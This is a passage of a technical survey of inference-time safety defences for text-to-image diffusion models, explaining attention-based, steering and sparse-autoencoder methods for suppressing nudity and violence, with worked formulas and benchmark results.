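A developer prepares the defence by generating a few unsafe images, outlining the unsafe parts with Grounded-SAM, and storing the attention outputs of the patches inside the outlines. Yang and colleagues got 29 stored patches for nudity from two images. Using eight images instead lowered the share of unsafe results only from 9.3% to 8.9%.

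During generation, UVR compares every patch of the new picture with the stored ones and flags those whose average similarity exceeds a threshold. It then keeps the strongest connected groups and drops isolated patches. For each flagged patch $i$, it recomputes the attention output:

$$O_i = (1-\alpha)\sum_j \text{softmax}(\lambda_{ij}\,a_{ij})\,V_j + \alpha\,\epsilon$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention score between patch $i$ and token $j$, $V_j$ is the information that token $j$ supplies, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. A factor $\lambda_{ij}$ below 1 weakens the link when the score is positive. For example, a score of 4 contributes $e^4 \approx 55$ before the softmax normalises the weights, but $\lambda_{ij} = 0.2$ reduces the score to 0.8 and its contribution to 2.2. If the score is negative, the same factor strengthens the link because it brings the score closer to zero.

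For pictures generated from text, UVR sets $\alpha$ to 0.999 in the start-up stage, so a flagged patch's attention output becomes almost pure noise. In the remaining steps, the model fills in the patch as it would any other noisy area, drawing mostly on other parts of the image.

Editing an existing picture requires a different approach, because an unsafe reference image keeps supplying detail for most of the run. UVR therefore weakens a flagged patch's links to the prompt and the reference image throughout the run, setting $\lambda_{ij}$ to 0.2 in the core of the region and 0.4 at its edge. It also slightly strengthens the patch's links to safe parts of the new picture.

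Yang and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1-dev and its editing version, FLUX.1 Kontext. The table gives the number of images in which NudeNet detected nudity.

| Test | No defence | SLD | UVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 854 sexual prompts from I2P | 207 | 46 | 40 |
| 1,039 prompts designed to get past safeguards | 449 | 220 | 97 |
| Edits of unsafe images made from the I2P prompts | 175 | 69 | 46 |
| Edits of unsafe images made from the evasive prompts | 402 | 319 | 151 |

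On ordinary sexual prompts, SLD, an older method, did almost as well as UVR. UVR did better on evasive prompts and edits, although 151 unsafe edits still got through in the hardest test. Yang and colleagues report an erasure rate of 91% for image generation, but this is the share of all 1,039 evasive prompts that gave a safe picture, including 590 that did so with no defence. The other 449 prompts gave unsafe pictures without a defence, and UVR cut that number by 78%.

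UVR barely changed how well images matched COCO captions, with a CLIP score of 31.32 compared with 31.31 for the undefended model. This is unsurprising, because few patches in an everyday photograph should resemble the stored ones. A harder test would use harmless pictures with patches that do resemble them, such as anatomical drawings. Yang and colleagues advise operators to add human oversight or a moderation tool that considers context for medical, educational or artistic uses.

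### Solving for a safer attention map

UVR multiplies attention scores by fixed factors. Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, instead search for new attention maps at every step. Their method runs the network once, records its maps $\Phi$, and looks for replacement maps $\varphi$ that make this sum small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi) = \lVert \varphi - \Phi_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\langle \varphi, W_{\text{unsafe}} \rangle + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\varphi \,\Vert\, \Phi)$$

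The first term penalises distance from a safe reference map, $\Phi_{\text{safe}}$, which comes from the base model. The middle term multiplies each attention weight by a learned number that reflects how strongly that weight is associated with unsafe images, then sums the results. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new maps move away from the originals. The full method sums these terms over all layers and heads.

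Suppose the weights at one position in the picture are 0.7 for "blood" and 0.3 for "tomato", the safe reference weights are 0.3 and 0.7, and $W_{\text{unsafe}}$ is 1 for "blood" and 0 for "tomato". With $\lambda = 1.5$, as in the experiments, the first two terms come to 0.32 + 1.05 = 1.37. Changing the weights to 0.2 and 0.8 reduces the total to 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32. The algorithm keeps the new maps close to the original ones by starting from them and taking only five small steps, so it doesn't calculate the last term directly. It then runs the network again with the new maps and uses the resulting prediction to update the latent.

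Azam and colleagues made their test difficult by adding a LoRA to FLUX.1-dev. A LoRA is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, and this one makes the model produce explicit images. Users can download such add-ons to undo a developer's weight edits. Erased Stable Diffusion, adapted to this model, gave no protection. NudeNet found nudity in 59.4% of the I2P images generated with it, compared with 56.3% of those generated with no defence.

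Introspective Attention Modulation reduced the figure to 39.6%. On SneakyPrompts, a collection of disguised requests, the rate fell from 81.5% to 70.5%. It was the best of the six defences tested on both sets, but it still let most disguised requests through, so an operator could hardly rely on it. Its CLIP scores were slightly higher than the undefended model's, so the remaining pictures still matched their prompts.

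The result also depends heavily on which model evaluates the images. Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, classified only 1.7% of the defended I2P images as unsafe, down from 8.1%. Some difference is expected because NudeNet detects exposed body parts while Qwen-VL assesses the whole picture, but the gap between 39.6% and 1.7% is too wide to rely on either number alone.

An operator can adjust the correction's strength, and nudity on I2P fell steadily from 53.3% at the weakest setting to 39.6% at the strongest. The paper labels this control an "introspection ratio", which by its definition should approach 1 as the correction grows, but its results list the strongest setting as 0.25 and the weakest as 0.5.

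### Choosing heads instead of regions

AEGIS selects attention heads in the network rather than regions of the picture. Huang and colleagues designed it for visual synonyms, which are harmless phrases whose images come to resemble forbidden ones during generation. A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' contributions, so they could compare each head's contribution with the one produced by an anchor prompt that openly describes violence or nudity. They then used a sparse classifier to find the heads whose resemblance to the anchor best separated unsafe prompts from harmless ones. For violence, about 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total importance.

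As a check, Huang and colleagues mixed synonyms with harmless prompts and collected the 20 strongest responses from each of the top five heads. For violence, 96 of these 100 came from unsafe generations, compared with 19 of 100 for five randomly chosen heads. For nudity, the figures were 100 and 9. The top heads also attended to the areas where blood or bare skin was forming, so changing those heads should mostly affect those areas, even though AEGIS uses no mask.

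At each denoising step, AEGIS changes the contribution $v$ of every selected head:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v \rVert\,\hat{a}, \qquad \omega = \min\!\Big(1, \max\!\Big(0, \frac{\cos(v,a)}{\beta}\Big)\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the anchor's contribution at the same head, $\hat{a}$ is its direction, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The gate $\omega$ is 0 when the cosine similarity between $v$ and the anchor is 0, and reaches 1 when the similarity reaches $\beta$.

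Suppose there are only two dimensions and the anchor points along the first axis, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. A contribution of (3, 4) has length 5 and similarity 0.6 to the anchor, so the gate opens fully and the result is (−2, 4). Removing only the part that matches the anchor would have given (0, 4), but Huang and colleagues found that weaker correction insufficient because the model could restore the unsafe content in later steps. A contribution of about (0.5, 5) has a similarity of only 0.1, so the gate opens to 0.2 and the result is (−0.5, 5).

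The following attack success rates are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are methods for producing disguised prompts, and the MMA-Diffusion set covers only nudity.

| Prompts | Nudity: no defence | SLD, strong | AEGIS | Violence: no defence | SLD, strong | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual synonyms | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| I2P | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
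| Ring-A-Bell | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

The 0.00 and 0.03 in the top row come from the kind of prompt that Huang and colleagues used to select the heads, though they kept separate prompts for training. The other rows are better evidence that the heads respond to unsafe content in general. AEGIS had the lowest rate, or tied for it, in every row except Ring-A-Bell nudity, where AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder, reached 0.01. But AdvUnlearn's FID on COCO captions was 77.4, compared with 68.6 for the undefended model and 69.0 and 66.7 for AEGIS with its nudity and violence settings. AEGIS's CLIP scores with those settings were 30.2 and 30.7, slightly below the undefended model's 30.9.

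Huang and colleagues also report that AEGIS does not wrongly suppress harmless lookalikes such as ketchup, which methods that prune parts of the network tend to damage. This is plausible because the gate applies only a weak correction when something weakly resembles the anchor. But the correction does not depend on whether the object is harmless. If the relevant heads respond to ketchup half as strongly as the gate's upper limit, AEGIS still applies half of the full push.

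Someone who types a visual synonym such as "spilled red paint" may be trying to get a picture of blood, or may simply want paint. A score of 0.00 means that the violence classifier no longer flagged any of the pictures, but it doesn't measure whether users who wanted red paint still got a convincing picture of it.

### Learning how hard to push

In all these methods, the developer fixes the rule that sets the strength of the change. Han and Lee instead trained a small network to set the strength while the image is being generated. Their method edits the predicted noise, as SLD does, and uses no attention maps. It narrows the change according to which parts of the unsafe direction the user's prompt also supports.

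At each value in the latent, let $\Delta_p$ be the prompted prediction minus the empty one, and $\Delta_u$ the unsafe prediction minus the empty one. If the two have opposite signs, or if $\Delta_u$ is smaller than 0.05 in size, the method leaves the value alone. Otherwise it forms a correction $d$ with the shared sign and the smaller of the two sizes, and computes

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{guided}} - \kappa\,a\,d$$

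where $\epsilon_{\text{guided}}$ is the ordinary guided prediction and $\kappa$ is a fixed constant. The network chooses $a$, between 0 (no change) and 1 (full strength). If $\Delta_p$ is 0.02 and $\Delta_u$ is 0.4, then $d$ is only 0.02, whereas SLD could subtract the full 0.4. The background of a picture should therefore change little unless the prompt and the unsafe concept both pull it the same way.

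The network acts every five steps of a 50-step run. It receives the current step, simple statistics of the latent and the predicted noise, and an estimate of how unsafe the picture looks. A small classifier makes this estimate from the predicted clean latent. Han and Lee trained the classifier to imitate two existing detectors, NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. The network also has a memory of earlier steps, so it can respond to a sudden rise in risk.

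Han and Lee trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. At every check, they rewarded a fall in the risk estimate and penalised strong interventions and large departures from the undefended run. Once the picture was finished, they added a reward for being attractive and matching the prompt, and a penalty for any remaining unsafe content. They used 1,400 training prompts from I2P and 1,400 captions from COCO.

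On 647 new I2P prompts, the learned method reduced the share of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 41% to 21%. The share was 23% with SLD's strongest setting and 21% with SAFREE, which removes unsafe directions from the prompt's embeddings. On disguised versions of the prompts, it was 17% with the learned method and 20% with each of the other two. Another table in the same paper gives 19% instead of 21%, a difference as large as most of the gaps between these methods.

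The learned method's benefit is clearer for image quality, measured by FID (lower is better). The undefended model scored 14.4, compared with 15.8 for the learned method, 17.1 for SAFREE and 18.8 for SLD. When Han and Lee fixed the strength at 0.5 instead of letting the network choose, FID rose to 17.2. Frequent feedback mattered more than the network's memory. Removing the rewards at intermediate steps raised the unsafe share from 19% to 31%, while removing the memory raised it only to 22%.

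A system trained to pass particular detectors may learn to exploit their mistakes. Han and Lee therefore also evaluated their method with Q16, an image classifier not used in training. They report a statistically significant advantage over SAFREE, but that test used a risk score derived from the two training detectors, so it doesn't rule out this problem.

### What a developer must prepare

All seven methods require the developer to decide beforehand what is forbidden, but they need that decision in different forms.

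| Method | How the developer specifies the concept | What the developer must train or locate |
|---|---|---|
| SLD | A written description | Nothing |
| Detect-and-Guide | A phrase, plus five unsafe images with outlines and three safe images | Adjusted embeddings |
| SafeCtrl | About ten images with outlines, plus pairs of safe and unsafe images | Detection and suppression modules |
| UVR | About two unsafe images with outlines | Stored patches and a threshold |
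| Introspective Attention Modulation | Labelled safe and unsafe examples | Weights for each attention head |
| AEGIS | An anchor phrase, plus unsafe and harmless prompts | The responsible heads |
| Han and Lee's method | An unsafe phrase, prompts and existing image detectors | A risk classifier and a control network |

SLD is the easiest to extend, because an operator can forbid something new by adding a few words. The methods that use outlines take more work, but less than one might expect, because Grounded-SAM can draw the outlines and Li and colleagues needed only about three labelled images for each concept they added after nudity. SafeCtrl's detection module learns from outlines, although Zhang and colleagues present the method as avoiding pixel-level labels. Only its suppression module does without them.

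A defence prepared for one generator may not work on another. Huang and colleagues repeat their search for the important attention heads in each model rather than assume that the same heads will matter. UVR's stored patches come from one block of FLUX.1, and its threshold varies by concept, from 0.3 for weapons to 0.6 for nudity. The automatic procedure that sets the threshold has to generate test images at many candidate values.

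Outlines also work only for harms that have a location in the picture. Blood, a gun or bare skin occupies particular patches, but harassment, one of I2P's seven categories, may depend on who is in the picture and how they relate to one another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Grounded-SAM is less reliable for abstract concepts. For such harms, a developer would have to start from a written description or from examples labelled as a whole.

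## What happens when activations are steered away from a concept?

Steering lets a developer define a harm with example prompts, without outlining it in any picture. The developer runs the model on prompts that ask for the harm and on similar prompts that don't, then compares the activations to find a direction that separates the two groups. In later runs, the system pushes activations along that direction towards the harmless side. The push has to be strong enough to remove the concept, but a strong push can also ruin the picture.

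### The difference between two averages

The simplest recipe averages one layer's activations over each group of prompts and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{unsafe}}$$

The result is called a steering vector. During generation, the system multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the layer's activations.

Suppose a layer has only two values, with a safe average of (1, 2) and an unsafe average of (4, 6). The steering vector is then (−3, −4). At full strength, it moves an activation of (5, 5) from a violent prompt to (2, 1), close to the safe average. But because the vector is fixed, it moves activations from harmless prompts just as far, so one already at the safe average ends up at (−2, −2).

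A projection adapts the push to each activation. The direction from safe to unsafe, scaled to length 1, is $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. The product $x \cdot d$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends in that direction, and subtracting that part gives

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

For (5, 5), the product is 3 + 4 = 7, so the result is (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). This leaves nothing along $d$, whereas the average safe activation has a product of 2.2. Removing only the excess, 4.8, would give about (2.1, 1.2). Removing all of a concept can therefore produce an activation that the network itself would seldom produce, whatever the prompt.

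### When to push, and where to

Conditioned Activation Transport (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with a learned map and adds a gate that controls when the map is applied. It is trained on 2,300 pairs of prompts written by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts in each pair are as similar as possible, except that one is harmful. For example, one pair describes a spiderweb tattoo on an elbow, with and without a swastika in the middle. The similarity matters because the difference between the two groups' average activations reflects everything that separates them, including irrelevant details such as the setting.

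At each step, and in each steered layer, the method averages the activations of all tokens into one vector $\bar{z}$ and gives every token the same shift:

$$z_i' = z_i + \alpha\, g(\bar{z})\,\big(T(\bar{z}) - \bar{z}\big)$$

The gate $g$ is 0 or 1, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $T$ is the map. One version of the gate uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $\bar{z}$ is from the average unsafe activation relative to how much unsafe activations vary in that direction. If they typically vary by 3 units along one axis and 1 unit along another, a point 3 units from the average is at distance 1 if it lies along the first axis and distance 3 if it lies along the second. The gate opens when $\bar{z}$ is within a distance that covers, for example, 95% of the unsafe training examples.

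The map $T$ is a small neural network. Its training minimises

$$\lVert z_{\text{safe}} - T(z_{\text{unsafe}})\rVert + \lambda\,\lVert z_{\text{safe}} - T(z_{\text{safe}})\rVert$$

The first term trains the map to turn an unsafe activation into its safe partner, and the second trains it to leave safe activations unchanged. A network can learn changes that a single vector can't represent. For instance, if the safe and unsafe groups have the same average but are distributed differently, the steering vector is zero.

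Chrabąszcz and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used ShieldGemma, an automatic safety classifier, to rate the images. The table gives selected results for the diffusion transformer Z-Image. Linear-ACT is an earlier method that rescales each activation value separately and adds an offset. The "box" gate opens when every activation value is within the range usual for unsafe examples.

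| Method | Gate | Unsafe images | CLIP score on harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | n/a | 33.9% | 0.35 |
| Steering vector | Box | 9.6% | 0.34 |
| Linear-ACT | Box | 2.6% | 0.22 |
| Conditioned Activation Transport | None | 7.0% | 0.33 |

Linear-ACT's low rate of unsafe images is misleading, because its CLIP score fell so far that many of its pictures probably no longer showed what the caption described. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that such methods often achieve safety by corrupting the image. The comparison between the new method and the plain steering vector is much closer. On about 230 test prompts, their percentages correspond to 16 and 22 unsafe images respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

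The best setting on Z-Image also has no gate, despite the method's name. With the Mahalanobis gate, 34.8% of images were unsafe, no better than with no defence. Perhaps the gate almost never opened on new prompts, because a boundary fitted to about 2,000 examples with more than 1,000 values each can be too tight. The second term in the training objective seems to protect harmless requests well enough without a gate.

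Another test steered the text encoder and the image-generating layers separately. Steering only the text encoder reduced unsafe images to 2.2%, with a CLIP score of 0.32. Steering only the image layers left the rate at 35.7%. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that a defence should steer both. That holds for Infinity, the other model they tested, which doesn't use diffusion. But on Z-Image, nearly all the benefit came from changing the representation of the prompt, and steering the image layers as well made the result slightly worse.

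Another weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that every token gets the same shift. If blood covers one corner of the chef's board, averaging over the whole picture weakens the signal, and the correction changes the tomato and the wall as much as the blood.

### Splitting an activation into features

A steering vector gives one direction for a whole collection of examples. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for many directions, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a long list of feature values $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

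$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores every feature, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes, and $b$ is a learned offset. Training needs no concept labels. It minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$, plus a term that reactivates features that have stopped responding.

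For example, if $b$ is zero, two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) could rebuild an activation of (3, 4) with values of 3 and 4. A third feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) could rebuild it alone with a value of 5. If only one feature may be active, the autoencoder learns to use the third, which may represent "horse".

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained autoencoders on two cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for objects and one for art styles. Each block outputs 1,280 values at each position of a 16×16 grid. Each autoencoder turns the values at a position into 20,480 features and keeps 32 of them. The object autoencoder's reconstruction missed 18% of the variation in the activations.

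To find the features for a concept $c$, Cywiński and Deja give each feature $i$ a score at each denoising step:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\mu_i(\text{with } c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{with } c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{without } c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{without } c)}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average value over a set of example prompts. A feature that accounts for 3% of all feature activity on horse prompts and 0.5% on other prompts scores 0.025. Most features score close to zero, and the method selected an average of 1.9 features per object.

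These features detected objects well. A simple classifier recognised the object at most steps from the selected features alone. Cywiński and Deja took the activations from the unprompted half of classifier-free guidance, so the features could not just reflect the prompt. When overlaid on the images, the butterfly features were active only on butterflies, whatever the style.

### Turning a feature down

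To remove a concept, SAeUron waits until one of its features exceeds that feature's usual average, then replaces the value $f$ with

$$f' = \gamma\,\mu_i(\text{with } c)\,f, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

Setting the feature to zero would cancel its contribution, while a negative value pushes the activation the opposite way. In the small example, the horse feature has a value of 5. If its average on horse prompts is 0.4 and $\gamma$ is −5, the new value is −10, and the activation changes from (3, 4) to (−6, −8), which is twice as long and points the opposite way.

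Cywiński and Deja tested this on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles, none of them harmful. Its main measure, unlearning accuracy, is how often a classifier fails to recognise a concept in images whose prompts asked for it. For styles, one feature and a multiplier of −1 were enough. Unlearning accuracy was 97%, and the classifiers still recognised other styles 99% of the time and objects 98% of the time. Objects were harder to remove, and the best multiplier varied by object from −1 to −30.

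One likely reason is that an unsupervised autoencoder often spreads a concept over several features. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) therefore continues the training with labels taken from the prompts and assigns one feature to each concept. Whenever the concept is present, training adds a penalty of $-\ln \sigma(v)$, where $v$ is the assigned feature's score before TopK and $\sigma$ maps $v$ to between 0 and 1. The penalty falls from 0.69 when $v$ is 0 to 0.05 when $v$ is 3, so training pushes the feature to respond strongly to the concept. For flowers, the highest feature score rose from 0.017 to 0.040.

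A developer then needs to tune only the multiplier, which takes 7 trials per concept instead of 210. The average multiplier also shrank in size, from −21 to −7. When the concepts removed were objects, unlearning accuracy rose from 87% to 95%, recognition of other objects from 86% to 91%, and recognition of styles from 74% to 88%. SalUn, which edits the model's weights, had a lower unlearning accuracy of 87%, but higher recognition of other objects (96%) and styles (nearly 100%).

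Removing several concepts at once revealed more damage to the others. With nine objects removed, SAEmnesia's unlearning accuracy was 92%, compared with 64% for SAeUron, but the average recognition rate for everything else was only 61% (48% for SAeUron). Labels also didn't fully separate similar concepts. Cats and dogs had the same most active feature at 10 steps of the run, the same number as in SAeUron.

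To measure nudity, the researchers generated an image for each I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted exposed body parts. The count was 743 for the undefended model, 18 with SAeUron and 47 with SAEmnesia. SAEmnesia's count fell to 9 when it altered two features instead of one, whereas SAeUron altered 205. The two-feature version used a multiplier of −600, but the formula also scales this by the feature's average value, which may be small.

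### Steering the prompt's representation

The evidence from Z-Image suggests that a developer may get much of the benefit by steering the text encoder alone. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) applies its autoencoder to the text encoder. The method is between a prompt defence and a constraint on the model's internal state, because the altered embeddings still feed every denoising step.

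Their method needs no scoring of features. The operator types a concept phrase, such as a list of words for nudity, and the encoder finds the features that the phrase activates. The method adds those features' directions to the user's prompt embedding $x$, with a negative strength $\lambda$:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\text{Enc}(x_{\text{concept}})\big)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to −0.5 subtracts half of what the autoencoder detects in the phrase. There is no gate, so the same subtraction applies to every request. A developer can reuse the autoencoder for new phrases, and in principle for any generator with the same text encoder.

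Steering with the autoencoder reduced the share of images with detected nudity on I2P from 17.8% to 0.36% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Putting the unwanted words in a negative prompt reduced it to 0.74%, so the autoencoder's advantage on these ordinary prompts was small in absolute terms. Kim and Ghadiyaram had also trained the autoencoder on the I2P prompts.

Steering had little effect on harmless images. The steered model's CLIP score on COCO captions was 30.8, compared with 31.3 for the undefended model. In a study with 22 volunteers and 50 safe images, 44.7% of choices favoured the steered version and 44.9% the original. These results are good evidence about ordinary requests, but the volunteers didn't rate images from which the method had removed nudity. Kim and Ghadiyaram note that strong steering can alter the identity of objects, such as the style of a bench.

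### Choosing where to intervene in a diffusion transformer

SAeUron and SAEmnesia rely on U-Net blocks that researchers have already linked to objects or styles. Diffusion transformers offer many possible locations for an autoencoder, with less guidance on which to choose. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeDIG, which ranks the locations before training an autoencoder at any of them.

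SafeDIG considers the text encoder, the "double-stream" blocks in which text and image tokens begin to mix, and the later "single-stream" blocks, which are closer to texture and layout. At each location, it subtracts the activations for harmful prompts from those for matching safe prompts. It then scores each combination of a location and a type of edit:

$$R = w_1 S_{\text{meaning}} + w_2 S_{\text{binding}} + w_3 S_{\text{stability}} - w_4 C$$

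$S_{\text{meaning}}$ measures how closely the differences align with the text embedding of the harm, and $S_{\text{binding}}$ measures how closely they align with the image tokens. $S_{\text{stability}}$ is high when the edit changes activations by similar amounts across examples and steps. $C$ covers running time, the size of the activations and the size of the edit. The method selects the combination with the best score. According to Xue and colleagues, the double-stream blocks often give the best balance between protecting against new harms and keeping protection against old ones.

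SafeDIG can also adapt to a new harm from a few examples. It freezes the encoder, which detects the features, and retrains only the decoder, which turns them back into activations. The thinking is that different harms share features but produce activations in different regions.

One type of edit, Blend, mixes the activation $a$ with the autoencoder's reconstruction:

$$a' = (1-\beta)\,a + \beta\,\hat{a}$$

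With $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the result always lies between the two. The other type, Repel, moves the activation away from a reconstruction built only from harmful features:

$$a' = a - \gamma\,(\hat{a}_{\text{harm}} - a)$$

Suppose an activation is the sum of a harmful part $h$ and a remainder $r$, and the reconstruction captures $h$ exactly. The formula then gives $h + (1+\gamma)\,r$, so Repel leaves the harmful part unchanged and amplifies everything else. The harmful part shrinks only relative to the rest, and the activation may grow, which helps explain why SafeDIG needs to limit the size of its edits.

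Xue and colleagues trained SafeDIG on six of I2P's categories and adapted it to the seventh, sexual content. They generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it.

| Model and content | No defence | Best rival | SafeDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, sexual | 16.5% | 14.9% | 8.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, all seven categories | 24.7% | 21.0% | 11.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, sexual | 29.6% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
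| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, all seven categories | 45.7% | 35.9% | 25.7% |

SafeDIG roughly halved the share of unsafe images in most tests, including for the category it had adapted to. But on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 55% of prompts still produced at least one unsafe image among ten, down from 78%, so a user who keeps trying has a good chance of getting one. The methods it was compared with may have been at a disadvantage, because the team had to adapt them to diffusion transformers. SAFREE, one of these methods, raised the overall share of unsafe images on FLUX.1-dev to 30.1%, which suggests that the adapted version did not suit that model.

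### Good detectors, poor handles

Unlearning accuracy measures whether a classifier still finds the removed concept in an image, so a picture of a horse that turns into a grey smear counts as a success. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) examined the pictures and activations behind such scores. Several of them had developed SAEmnesia, so they were partly criticising their own earlier work.

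One study examined four systems: SAeUron, SAEmnesia, G-SAE (a supervised autoencoder adapted from language models for the study) and an autoencoder for SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator. The researchers first recorded activations, with and without steering, at the positions where each system detected an object. At the median multiplier, between 19% and 84% of the steered values fell outside the normal range. An activation's overall length is normally around 100, but steered activations could reach 1,000.

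An autoencoder feature can be very good at detecting a horse but poor at removing it, because the autoencoder detects a feature with one set of weights, in the encoder, and writes it back with another, in the decoder. The decoder is trained to rebuild real activations from ordinary feature values, which are rarely negative, so training does not guarantee how the rest of the network will respond to a value of −10.

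To count damaged images, Cassano and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, to detect nearly uniform pictures, ghostly silhouettes and blobs that clash with their surroundings. They applied the same test to patch replacement, their proposed alternative.

| System | Values outside normal range when steered | Artefacts, no intervention | Artefacts, steering | Artefacts, patch replacement |
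|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 2% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 2% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 2% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo autoencoder | 83.7% | 1% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

People found artefacts in more of the steered pictures than the automatic count did. Eighteen annotators looked at 150 images and, by majority vote, found artefacts in none of the ordinary pictures, 90.7% of SAEmnesia's and 10.0% of those made with patch replacement. On the same images, Qwen2-VL reported artefacts in 10.0%, 39.5% and 14.0%, respectively. The automatic count therefore seems to miss more than half of the damage that steering causes, so the rates of 43% to 61% are probably too low.

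In a second study, 26 people compared SAEmnesia's pictures with the replacement versions in 47 pairs. They preferred the replacement in 885 of 1,183 judgements and SAEmnesia's picture in 42. They rated both pictures bad in 231 judgements, about a fifth of the total, and both good in 25.

Earlier evaluations could miss this problem because they measured quality mostly with FID and CLIP scores on COCO captions, which rarely activate a nudity feature. *SAEmnesia* also used gentler settings for its example pictures than for its benchmark, with a multiplier of −1 and steering only in the last 25 steps. Cassano and colleagues limited steering to these steps to reduce artefacts.

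The link between unusual activations and artefacts is convincing but loose. G-SAE had the fewest artefacts of the four, yet over 99% of its steered activations had lengths outside the normal range. Some departures from the normal range evidently do more harm than others. For SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja describe adding back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, but the equations in *Look But Don't Touch* omit this step. If the tests omitted it too, some of SAeUron's damage came from imperfect reconstruction.

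### Replacing patches instead of steering them

Patch replacement keeps the autoencoder as a detector but drops the multipliers. At each step, it flags every position where a feature linked to the concept exceeds its average, along with the neighbouring positions. It then replaces each flagged activation with a copy of one from a random unflagged position in the same picture. If blood is forming on the chef's board, the method might copy in activations from the wall or the worktop, and the later layers blend them into the scene. The network has just produced every copied activation, so the values are normal, though they may be in an unusual place.

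Without the margin of neighbouring positions, unlearning accuracy with SAeUron's features fell from 85% to 49%, so traces of an object extend beyond the positions where the features detect it. Copying from the nearest unflagged position worked worse than copying from a random one, perhaps because nearby positions still carry some of the object.

The next table shows what replacement did to the UnlearnCanvas scores. Each cell gives the result with steering, then with replacement.

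| System | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87% → 85% | 86% → 81% | 74% → 87% |
| SAEmnesia | 95% → 91% | 91% → 92% | 88% → 98% |
| G-SAE | 78% → 94% | 96% → 96% | 96% → 96% |
| SDXL Turbo autoencoder | 14% → 14% | 86% → 86% | n/a |

SAeUron and SAEmnesia lost a little unlearning accuracy, which is reasonable given how much cleaner their pictures became, and G-SAE's accuracy rose a lot. The 8% artefact rate on SDXL Turbo makes that result look much better than it is, because the object was still recognisable in 86% of the pictures. The benchmark's classifiers were also not designed for that model's images.

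Results varied greatly between objects. With SAeUron's features, replacement cut the artefact rate from 98% to 4% for birds, from 75% to 6% for bears and from 88% to 27% for cats. The rate fell only from 57% to 53% for dogs and stayed at 31% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the features detect each object, since a method that flags the wrong positions will overwrite the wrong parts of the picture.

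The failure on humans matters most for safety, because nudity and much violence involve people. On I2P's prompts, replacement reduced SAEmnesia's count of exposed body parts from 47 to 27 but raised SAEuron's from 18 to 21. With SAEmnesia's ordinary steering, 98% of the altered pictures had artefacts, so NudeNet may have found little nudity in the earlier results partly because there was little left to recognise. Replacement reduced the artefact rate to 39.7%, which is still far too high for a public service.

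Replacement also needs harmless activations to copy from elsewhere in the picture. In a close-up of a body, the features may flag every position, which leaves nothing to copy, so the method fills the picture's activations with random noise. In a wider scene, copying from the background tends to remove the person instead of adding clothes.

### Do other steering methods avoid the problem?

Steering can push activations out of their normal range even without an autoencoder, as Linear-ACT's collapse on Z-Image suggests. Conditioned Activation Transport addresses this more directly than SAeUron because it learns to steer towards activations from real safe prompts. However, it targets only the average over all tokens, and adding the same shift to each token can still push some of them out of range. Its evaluation checks whether steered pictures contain unsafe content and whether harmless pictures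 match their captions. Neither check would reliably catch a grey patch in a picture that is no longer violent.

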